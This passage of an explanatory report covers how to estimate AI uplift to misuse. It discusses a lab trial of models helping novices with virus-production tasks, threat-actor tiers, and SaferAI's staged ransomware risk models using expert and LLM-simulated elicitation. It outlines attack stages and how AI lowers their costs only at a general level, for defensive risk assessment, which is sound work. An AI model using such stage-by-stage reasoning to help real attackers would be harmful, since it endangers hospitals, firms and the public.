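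The taxonomy leaves out intent and willingness to risk being caught. This may not matter much when testing what people can do with a model, but it matters a great deal when estimating how many people would try. Two groups could have identical profiles even if only one of them would give up at an identity check. It is also unclear whether different assessors would place the same group in the same tiers. Zhang evaluated the taxonomy himself against thirteen published conditions for a good classification, none of which covers agreement between assessors.

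### What a laboratory trial showed about novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

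For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Each person worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

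Hong and colleagues' primary result, chosen before the trial started, was the share of people who completed all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be without them, or multiplying it by 2.6.

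The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, given the success rate they saw in the internet group.

They then pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit happens to match the earlier one, but this estimate is for a single task, not for completing the sequence. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit, though most of the evidence comes from the unplanned analyses.

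The trial is good evidence against a very large effect for novices working alone with mid-2025 models. If the models had made people ten times as likely to complete the central tasks, about 50 of the 77 would have done so. But the trial can't rule out that the models doubled the likelihood.

Even among novices, how much the models help depends on the task. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices using several models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices using ordinary internet search. Hong and colleagues found far less benefit in laboratory work than that study alone would suggest, and both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

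We can learn little about trained teams from the trial. An expert might gain less from a model than a novice would, because she already knows most of what it could provide, or more, because she can recognise a wrong answer. The models in the trial often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice such errors. A team could also divide up the work, which the participants were not allowed to do.

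In other ways, the participants had an easier task than a real attacker would. They had a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked, and they had no reason to hide what they were doing. An attacker who had to buy the equipment without attracting attention might fail before reaching the first task.

The results also do not carry over to later models. Participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and they used no model released after August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer who cited the trial in a safety case for a new model would have to show that the model is no more helpful than those used in the trial, and that the attackers of concern resemble inexperienced undergraduates.

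### Attackers who respond to the defence

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for accidents. Reinforcing a pipe does not make the pump next to it more likely to fail, but a ransomware group that encounters a better email filter at a hospital may start sending false support requests instead. An assessor can still give a probability for the group's next move, in Kaplan and Garrick's sense of a degree of confidence, but that probability may stop being right once the hospital acts on it or the group reads it.

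Several methods for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists multiply three numbers: the chance that someone attacks a target (threat), the chance that the attack succeeds (vulnerability) and the loss if it does (consequence). Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that such methods can be a poor guide to where to spend money on defence, partly because the formula omits correlations between the three numbers, which can reverse the ranking of targets.

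In an invented example, a hospital would lose $1 million from a successful attack on either its billing system or its patient portal. Each month there is a 20% chance of an attack on billing and a 30% chance of one on the portal, and testers find that an attack on either would succeed half the time. Multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance of success and the loss gives expected monthly losses of $100,000 for billing and $150,000 for the portal, so the hospital protects the portal first. But the billing system is vulnerable only in months when a software update is overdue, and attackers scan for overdue updates and attack only then. All their attacks on billing therefore succeed, and the true expected monthly loss for billing is $200,000, more than for the portal.

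The hospital can fix this by estimating the chance of success in the months when attackers choose to strike, instead of in an average month. That does not help if the attackers change their plans because of a new defence. Say the hospital can afford one of two improvements, with these effects on the share of attacks that succeed:

| | Attack by email | Attack by false support request |
|---|---|---|
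| No change | 30% | 20% |
| Better email filter | 5% | 20% |
| Tighter permissions | 18% | 12% |

The attackers now use email. If the assessor assumes they always will, the filter is the better choice, because it cuts their success rate to 5% rather than 18%. But if the attackers respond to the filter by switching to support requests, they succeed 20% of the time, and the hospital should have tightened permissions instead.

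The US government faced this objection over its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security completed in January 2006, according to the National Academies. The department asked for an outside review, and the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also criticised the models as needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support, and the department for failing to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

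The review is strong evidence that this assessment was poor, but weaker evidence that probabilities can't be used to assess risks from adversaries, because the assessment's corrupted arithmetic would have made it unreliable even for accidents.

Game theory offers one answer to the objection. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox recommending two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence and uses those predictions to choose one. The hospital should tighten permissions, because the attackers' best response would succeed 18% of the time against tighter permissions and 20% of the time against the filter.

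A two-level model assumes that attackers find out about the defence and respond well. A state agency preparing an OC4 operation might do both, but someone sending the same link to a million addresses may never learn that one hospital has bought a filter. Whether the model is realistic therefore depends partly on the actor's profile.

In adversarial risk analysis, the assessor models the attackers' decision from the defender's side, assigning probabilities to what they want, what they know and therefore what they will do. The method does not assume that attackers always find the best response. If the hospital thinks there is a 60% chance that the attackers will switch to support requests, their expected success rate against the filter is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%, which is lower than the 18% expected with tighter permissions. The filter remains the better choice unless the chance of switching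 exceeds about 87%, so the hospital only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure.

Defenders of the threat formula have reasonably objected that toy examples like these do not show that the alternatives would work for a whole country. One counterexample disproves the claim that the formula always gives the right priorities, but a national assessment would need estimates of what many groups want and know about thousands of targets. Those estimates could easily be worse than the ones they replaced.

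A simpler answer is to keep the probabilities and update them often. After the review, the Department of Homeland Security said it would incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in its two-yearly updates. Two years might be soon enough for a slow weapons programme, but a ransomware group can change how it breaks into a hospital's network in an afternoon. Murray and colleagues designed their cyber models so that analysts can update the estimates with new benchmark scores as AI improves, but those scores don't show how attackers will respond to a new filter.

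Updating a risk assessment also depends on someone noticing that attackers have changed their methods. If attackers practise on their own computers using models with published weights, the first evidence of a new method may be a real attack, such as ransomware that locks a hospital's computers.

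## Splitting a scenario into stages and combining the estimates

An assessor who has described a type of attacker still has to estimate how much harm such attackers will cause in a year. In the method that SaferAI published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues calculate this by multiplying four factors:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

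The first two factors give the number of attacks, and the third reduces it to the number of successful ones. "Expected" harm is an average over everything that might happen, so the harm in a particular year could be much higher or lower. Murray and colleagues estimate actors and attempts separately because AI could raise the number of attacks either by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried or by letting existing groups work faster.

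### SaferAI's six steps

The six steps are to choose the scenarios, split each one into factors and stages, estimate the factors as they would be without AI, choose risk indicators (such as benchmark scores), estimate the factors again for a model with a given score, and combine the results.

For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues took the actors from RAND's OC scale, the targets from government lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors, or types of attack, from a list by Google DeepMind. These lists allow 560 combinations, far too many to model.

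To reduce the number of scenarios, Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common in the past and removed near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attackers noticeably, which left nine. Two pairs of these differ mainly in the size of the target, so that the team could examine whether AI helps the same kind of attacker take on larger victims.

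The team left out attacks in which it expected AI to make little difference, so the average uplift across the nine scenarios would probably overstate the uplift across all cybercrime. The scenarios also favour familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues accept this because they expected new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total over the 12 months they considered. That argument would be weaker for a five-year forecast.

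For the stages, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as getting into a network, and many techniques for achieving each one. They decided against drawing every path through one typical company network because one network could not represent the variety of real ones, little data exists at that level of detail, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

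A tactic becomes a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. Some tactics get a probability of 100% because the model already counts their failures elsewhere. For example, a group that can't find a suitable victim never launches an attack, so this failure already lowers the estimated number of attempts. If the assessor also lowered the tactic's probability of success, the same failure would count twice.

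There is no obvious point at which to stop splitting a scenario. Murray and colleagues argue that narrow questions are easier for experts to answer and easier to match to a benchmark. But narrow questions cover only the methods someone has listed, while an expert asked whether a state agency will get into a network can also allow for unlisted ones. Experts may also imagine a different attack for each narrow question, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues generally stop splitting a stage once an expert could reasonably estimate it.

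### A worked example

In this invented example, ransomware groups attack mid-sized firms. An attack succeeds if the group gets into the network, gains administrator rights, reaches the servers and locks the files.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
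| Chance of then gaining administrator rights | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 |
| Chance of then reaching the servers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Chance of then locking the files | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Expected annual harm | $30 million | $113.4 million | 3.78 |

Without AI, the groups launch 500 attacks a year. On average, 250 get into the network, 150 gain administrator rights, 60 reach the servers and 30 lock the files. The overall probability of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. At $1 million per successful attack, the annual cost is $30 million.

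With AI, the groups launch 900 attacks, each with a success probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126. That gives an average of 113.4 successes and $113.4 million in harm. The uplift is $83.4 million a year, and the harm is 3.78 times what it is without AI.

The ratio has two parts. The number of attacks rises by a factor of 1.8, which Murray and colleagues call volume uplift, and the probability that an attack succeeds rises by a factor of 2.1, which they call efficacy uplift. The probability of success rises by no more than 25% at any single stage, but the four improvements together more than double the attackers' overall success rate.

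### Dividing the increase among its causes

The extra $83.4 million is harder to divide between the number of attacks and the success rate, because the split depends on which rises first, and that order is arbitrary. If the number of attacks rises first, it adds $24 million, and the higher success rate then adds $59.4 million. If the success rate rises first, it adds $33 million, and the extra attacks then add $50.4 million.

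The Shapley value, from game theory, solves this by averaging a factor's contribution over every possible order. Here volume accounts for $37.2 million and success for $46.2 million, which add up to the full increase.

Murray and colleagues apply the Shapley value to the logarithm of the harm instead of the harm itself. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order and there is no need to average:

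ln 3.78 = ln 1.8 + ln 2.1, or 1.33 = 0.59 + 0.74

On this scale, volume accounts for 44% of the increase and success for 56%. By the same calculation, the larger number of actors accounts for about 30%, more than any other row of the table. Among the stages, reaching the servers accounts for the most, at 17%.

These shares do not measure how much harm a defender could prevent. A safeguard that removed AI's whole effect on success would reduce the harm from $113.4 million to $54 million, eliminating 71% of the increase. A safeguard that instead removed the whole effect on volume would reduce the harm to $63 million, eliminating 60% of the increase. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because each extra attack does more harm when attacks succeed more often.

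The shares can also mislead when AI makes something harder for attackers. Murray and colleagues give such a factor a negative share and scale the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If AI doubled the probability of success but halved the number of attempts, the shares would be 50% and −50%, even though the total harm would stay the same. Readers therefore need the total as well as the shares.

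### Why each stage depends on the ones before it

Each stage's probability must apply only to attacks that have passed all the earlier stages. For four stages, the rule is:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × P(s₄ | s₁, s₂, s₃)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(s₂ | s₁) is the probability that the attackers pass the second stage given that they passed the first. The rule holds whether or not the stages are independent, but an assessor can easily put the wrong numbers into it.

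Suppose security testers find that each of an attack's four stages would work at half of all firms. If the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the probability of success at the others, the probability that all four work is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. But if the same half of firms have neglected their security altogether, so that every stage works there and none works anywhere else, attackers who pass the first stage pass all of them, and the probability is 0.5. Out of 500 attacks, about 31 would succeed in the first case and 250 in the second.

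Dependence between stages can also make attacks less likely to succeed. A quick, noisy break-in might alert the firm's security staff, who then stop the attackers before they reach the servers. The later stages are then less likely to work after a successful break-in than they would be in general.

Murray and colleagues simplify the rule by asking experts to assume only that the attackers passed the previous stage. This gives the same answer as long as passing that stage means the attackers also passed every earlier one. Otherwise, an expert might give a probability that does not fit the scenario. For example, an expert asked about an intruder with administrator rights might picture a dishonest employee who never had to break in.

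The four main factors can also depend on each other, a problem like the one Cox found in the threat formula. In the example without AI, suppose that half of the 100 groups make nine attempts a year with a 10% success rate, while the others make one attempt with a 2% success rate. The averages per group are still five attempts and 6%, but the groups achieve 46 successes rather than 30 because the more capable groups attack more often. Averaging the success rate over attempts rather than over groups avoids this error.

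### Several ways through one stage

Attackers can often pass a stage in more than one way. Murray and colleagues split some tactics into techniques and combine them using three rules. AND applies if the attackers need every technique, and OR applies if any one is enough and they can try them all. CHOICE applies if any one is enough but they can try only one, as when thieves could send stolen data out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both could expose them.

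Suppose a deceptive email would get the ransomware group into a third of firms, and a software flaw would get it into a quarter. If p and q are these two probabilities and w is the chance that the group chooses the email, the three rules give:

| Rule | Calculation for independent techniques | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| AND | p × q | 1/12 |
| OR | p + q − p × q | 1/2 |
| CHOICE | w × p + (1 − w) × q | Between 1/4 and 1/3 |

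In the OR calculation, the assessor subtracts p × q to avoid double-counting firms where both techniques would work. The result, one half, is the figure for getting into the network in the example without AI. Using CHOICE by mistake would lower that figure, and therefore the whole estimate of harm, by at least a third.

Dependence has the opposite effect here. If every firm with the software flaw would also fall for the email, trying both techniques gets the group into a third of firms rather than half. So when weaknesses tend to occur in the same firms, assuming independence makes an OR estimate too high but the estimate for a chain of stages too low. In a model with both, it may be hard to tell whether the overall estimate is too high or too low.

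### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo sampling

A Bayesian network can represent these connections. It is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one point to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first.

Suppose an attack has four stages, and half of firms have weak security while the other half have strong security. Each stage succeeds 80% of the time at a weak firm and 20% of the time at a strong one. In the diagram, arrows run from "security" to each of the four stages. Averaged across all firms, each stage succeeds half the time. But once attackers have passed the first stage, there is an 80% chance that they are in a weak firm, so their chance of passing the second is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their chances of passing the third and fourth stages, having passed the earlier ones, are about 0.76 and 0.79. The probability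 that the whole attack succeeds is about 0.21, more than three times the 0.0625 that independent stages would give.

In Murray and colleagues' networks, arrows run from benchmark scores to the factors, such as the number of actors and the chance of passing each stage, so an analyst can enter a higher score and see how the estimated harm changes. The networks leave out some connections, because a full set would need many more estimates. An analyst can use them to estimate the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but not, for example, the probability that attackers pass one stage if they failed at another.

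Monte Carlo sampling deals with uncertainty about the numbers. An expert gives a best guess and a range for each factor, rather than a single value such as exactly 100 groups. A computer draws a random value for every factor, choosing values the expert considers more likely more often, and calculates the expected annual harm. It repeats this many times and records the results. If 10% of the results are above $80 million, the model gives a 10% chance that the expected annual harm exceeds $80 million.

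Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from a single expert. Otherwise, a draw could combine one expert's high estimates with another's low ones, and the result might not match any expert's view.

The calculation also avoids the mistake of treating a quantity's most likely value as its average. For quantities such as the number of actors, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the most likely number of groups is 100, but there could be as few as 50 or as many as 300, the average is 125. With the other factors unchanged, this raises the expected harm without AI from $30 million to $37.5 million.

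The spread of results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average, not how much the harm varies from year to year. Suppose everyone agrees that the average successful attack costs $1 million, but 99% of attacks cost $500,000 and the other 1% cost $50.5 million. If there are exactly 30 successful attacks a year, the total is $15 million in about three years out of four and at least $65 million in the others. The model would give an expected harm of $30 million with no uncertainty, even though no year could cost that amount.

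Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the risk when rare attacks cause much of the harm. For example, someone who has seen only typical ransomware cases might reasonably put the average harm at $500,000, which would halve the estimated total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the rare attacks separately.

### Estimating costs instead of probabilities

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) estimate how much AI reduces the money, time or skill needed for an attack. They argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could sharply reduce these requirements for the stages where they used to be high. For example, experts can spend months finding a software flaw that nobody else knows about, which has largely limited attacks using such flaws to well-resourced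 groups.

Their framework resembles the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. First, they chose a basket of seven types of attack, using records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and other incident data. They then identified bottlenecks, defined as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's resources, and tested a model on skills needed at those stages. Finally, an assessor combines the measured savings into a score for the model.

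To check the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to test them, about each stage of 13 major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. The experts estimated how many working days and how much money a typical Google specialist would need to repeat each stage without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

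Preparing the attack tools, or "weaponization", took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks. Research on the target took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. The dollar averages are much less reliable. The last stage, in which attackers carry out their goal, cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without one of the 13 attacks, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

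Rodriguez and colleagues then gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It did best on avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst on exploiting software flaws, with about 6%. They concluded that the models of early 2025 could help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but did not enable breakthroughs. That conclusion does not apply to the much more capable models released since.

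A success rate also doesn't measure how much work a model saves an attacker. A model that solves 40% of the challenges might save 40% of the work, or hardly any if the attacker has to check every answer. Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a heat map of possible savings, so readers still have to judge how much work the model would save.

The expensive stages matter because they leave the most room for savings. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $60,000 is for writing the malicious software, $20,000 for research, $8,000 for delivery, $7,000 for installation and $5,000 for everything else. If AI cuts the cost of writing the software by three quarters, the total falls to $55,000, whereas free delivery would have saved only $8,000. After the software cost falls, delivery makes up about 15% of the new total and installation about 13%, so both become bottlenecks under the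 10% rule. An assessor who kept testing only the original bottlenecks, software and research, would miss them. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the analysis, which should help catch such changes.

Looking only at cost can also obscure a stage at which most attacks fail. Sending a deceptive email costs almost nothing, but if only one in 1,000 works, a tool that makes these emails more convincing could greatly increase the risk. Murray and colleagues use probabilities partly because they are easier to combine than costs, which mix time, money and knowledge. They concede that cost may be a simpler measure of uplift, and consider the two approaches complementary.

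An assessor can divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success to get the average cost per success. In the ransomware example, suppose each attempt costs a group $10,000. Without AI, the average cost per success is $10,000 / 0.06, or about $167,000. With AI, the average falls to about $79,000 because more attempts succeed. If AI also halves the cost of an attempt, the average falls to about $40,000.

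### When profits and defences change

The cost per success helps show whether an attack is worth trying, but Rodriguez and colleagues do not estimate how many more attacks a saving would cause or how much harm those attacks would do. A small saving that makes a common crime profitable could matter more than a large saving on an attack few people want to carry out.

Murray and colleagues estimate both the number of attacks and the harm, but they do not connect the number of actors to the probability of success, although they acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers. If a successful attack in the invented example brings in an average ransom of $200,000, the average profit per attempt is $2,000 without AI and $15,200 with it, even if AI does not make attempts any cheaper. That increase might attract far more than the 50 extra groups in the table. With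 300 groups instead of 150, the expected annual harm would be $226.8 million.

Firms would respond too. If better detection halved the attackers' chance of locking the files, the harm would fall back to $113.4 million. The original estimate would then be right, but only because two large errors cancelled out. Murray and colleagues kept defences constant in their models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI model, so they left out the developer's safeguards.

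Experts can account for some of these responses in their estimates. Murray and colleagues asked their experts to consider whether AI would attract less skilled criminals. The same experts estimated every factor in a scenario, so they could keep their answers consistent. But the calculation does not update the other factors when an analyst changes one.

This matters most when an analyst uses the model to evaluate a new defence. Suppose she starts from the original estimate with AI and halves the chance of locking the files. The modelled harm then falls from $113.4 million to $56.7 million, with 150 groups still making six attempts each. But the groups' profit per attempt would also drop, from $15,200 to $2,600. The defence is worth more than the model shows if some groups give up as a result, and less if some turn to firms outside the scenario.

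## Where the numbers come from: experts, benchmarks and language models

The ransomware example used invented figures. In a real assessment, someone has to find out how many groups there are, how often they pass each stage and what a successful attack costs, and then judge how AI would change each of these.

For the figures without AI, Murray and colleagues drew on reports from police and government agencies, security companies' statistics, news coverage and case studies. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed the figures for each scenario. Such sources cover successful attacks better than failed ones, because attackers publish little, and mostly about attacks that worked. Victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation, and they can't report one they never noticed. An analyst may therefore have a fair count of successful attacks but only a guess at the number of attempts. If she uses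 that guess to work out the success rate, the error cancels in the total, because overestimating the attempts makes the success rate too low by the same factor. But she would still misjudge how well firms' defences work.

The figures with AI are harder to estimate because no records connect a model's test scores with attackers' results. Murray and colleagues asked experts for these figures, using a procedure called the IDEA protocol.

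### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then answer again. Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with decisions on biosecurity, and refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) explains how to run it.

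A coordinator recruits a varied group, ideally of 10 to 20 people, although groups improve only slightly beyond 6 to 12. Variety matters because age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well. Each expert investigates the questions alone, though they may consult anyone outside the group, and answers in private. The group then discusses the answers, which are shown under code names. A facilitator might ask what could make the true figure much higher than most people think. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these into a group figure, usually by averaging.

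For a quantity such as the number of ransomware groups, each expert answers a question in four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The order matters because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they set the limits. Starting with the limits makes them think about evidence for unusual values. The word "plausible" discourages limits too wide to be useful. Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth part for the chance of a single event, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability.

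Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst adjusts every range to the same level before the discussion. If L, U and B are the lowest value, highest value and best guess, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level, the new limits are:

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess is 100 groups, and she is 60% confident that the number is between 50 and 300. Rescaled to a common confidence level of 80%, her range becomes 33 to 367. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they had to choose their own confidence level, which is a reason to ask for it even though the analyst then replaces it. The rescaling formula is only a convenience for comparing answers. It can give a negative number of groups, in which case the analyst cuts the range off at zero.

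Hemming and colleagues give an example in which a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a figure of 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. In another group, though, the odd one out might have been the only person who was right, and the same pressure to explain her answer could have led her to abandon it.

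Some wider evidence supports the protocol. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that it did well against prediction markets in early studies, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using it have accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. People who developed the protocol wrote the second paper, and both kinds of question have answers that researchers can check. Hemming and colleagues accept that a structured procedure doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. When nobody can check the answers, they think the best test is to give the same experts similar questions with known answers.

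Another procedure, the classical method, uses such test questions to weight each expert's judgements. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) cautions that this often gives all the weight to a very small minority of the experts, and sometimes to one person. The same paper notes that both the classical method and the standard form of IDEA treat the experts' judgements as independent. Judgements are unlikely to be independent when the experts have read the same reports and discussed them together, and averaging does not remove an error that all the experts share.

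### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, in which an OC3 group attacks a small or medium-sized firm with ransomware. The experts were a convenience sample, so people already interested in AI risk may have been more likely to accept.

The team chose two benchmarks from about two dozen to describe how capable an AI model was. They rejected most of the others because those used multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards, and a model has to detect, exploit or fix them. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team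 had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and had an expert check some of them.

The team then picked five tasks from each benchmark, from easy to hard. For each task, an expert imagined a model that could solve it and all the easier tasks, and estimated what criminals could do with that model's help. The scenario had ten factors to estimate, such as the number of groups and the chance of getting into the network. With five tasks for each factor, every expert made 50 estimates.

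For each estimate, the experts answered the four parts of the IDEA question and explained their answers in writing. They went through the whole set twice, and between rounds they discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. Murray and colleagues estimate that one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, they did not ask about any stage that attackers already passed at least 85% of the time.

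The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If attackers pass a stage 60% of the time without AI, an expert can raise that figure by at most two thirds, but could multiply the number of groups by ten. The disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while the disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

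Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less sure of themselves when their answers were far from the group's average. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far the best guesses were from the average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert always gave wider ranges when further from the group, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations went from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, but someone who has spent years tracking ransomware groups could reasonably be confident in an unusual estimate. An expert with a high correlation could still be wrong, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

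Some experts gave odd answers. One gave an estimate three times lower than the figure without AI, which they had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to one factor, which could be carelessness or a sensible way to indicate that the benchmark was unrelated to the factor.

The simulation gave all nine experts equal weight, so a single very high answer could dominate the result. If eight experts put the annual harm at $10 million and the ninth puts it at $1 billion, the average is $120 million, which is 12 times what eight of the nine estimated. Similarly, the average total harm in the study was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

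### Language models in place of experts

The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, and human experts could not supply them at that pace. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They prompted the model to work through the steps of a benchmark task, consider how the ability to complete it would help an attacker, and make a first estimate with a range before giving a final answer. A second round made little difference to the quality, so the team used one. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

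The team also ran the language model on the small-firm ransomware scenario and compared its estimates with those of human experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

The close match on probabilities offers limited reassurance, because the experts and the model started from the same figures without AI and neither could go above 100%, which left them limited room to disagree. The gaps in their estimates of quantities also multiply when total harm is calculated. If the model's estimates for the number of groups and the damage per attack were each 70% lower than the experts', its total would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of theirs, assuming everything else matched. In the study, the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than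 ten times the model's.

Nobody knows whether the real or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The five simulated experts varied less than the nine real ones, which might reflect agreement or might be because the same model simulated all five. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, although they were told in the prompt that it could solve the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model's estimates may reflect the difficulty of the tasks better than their own ranking does, but they don't know.

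Murray and colleagues also report that the estimates changed in the right direction when they described a stronger attacker or a better defended firm. When they switched between Cybench and BountyBench, using real models' scores on each, the estimated uplift changed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These checks show that the method is consistent, but its estimates could still be systematically too high or too low.

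### Results for the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues calculated expected annual harm at two levels of AI ability. The first represented the best models of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench tasks and a coding agent based on OpenAI's o3 solved 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The second represented a future model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

With AI at its October 2025 level, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for amateurs who send deceptive emails and then alter invoices, because the language model predicted that AI would help them research victims and write more personal messages. An AI that solved every benchmark task would raise the expected harm further. For attacks on large infrastructure, for example, the language model estimated that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help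 with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI that solved every task probably could.

None of the four main factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor, and one reason the language model gave was the danger of attracting the police. There was also no clear sign that AI would let ransomware groups move from small firms to large ones. The results for small and large infrastructure were mixed.

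In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by the most capable states, AI appeared to reduce the harm. One explanation in the language model's output was that an unreliable tool could mislead skilled attackers and waste their time, with the caveat that a top state agency would probably manage to limit this.

The other explanation is statistical. In an invented example, the number of groups without AI is most likely 100, but could be as low as 50 or as high as 900. By the averaging formula in the previous section, the mean is (50 + 4 × 100 + 900) / 6 = 225. If the language model then raises the most likely number to 120 but narrows the range to between 80 and 160, the mean falls to 120. The mean has fallen by almost half, although the most likely number rose by 20%, only because the language model left out the small chance of a very high number. Murray and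 colleagues found that the language model often narrowed the ranges in this way.

They think the two causes worked together, so the decrease may be largely an artefact. The same narrowing also lowered individual factors in three other scenarios (data theft, the sale of stolen passwords and attacks that overload websites), but increases in other factors hid the effect. Some of the seven increases may therefore be too small.

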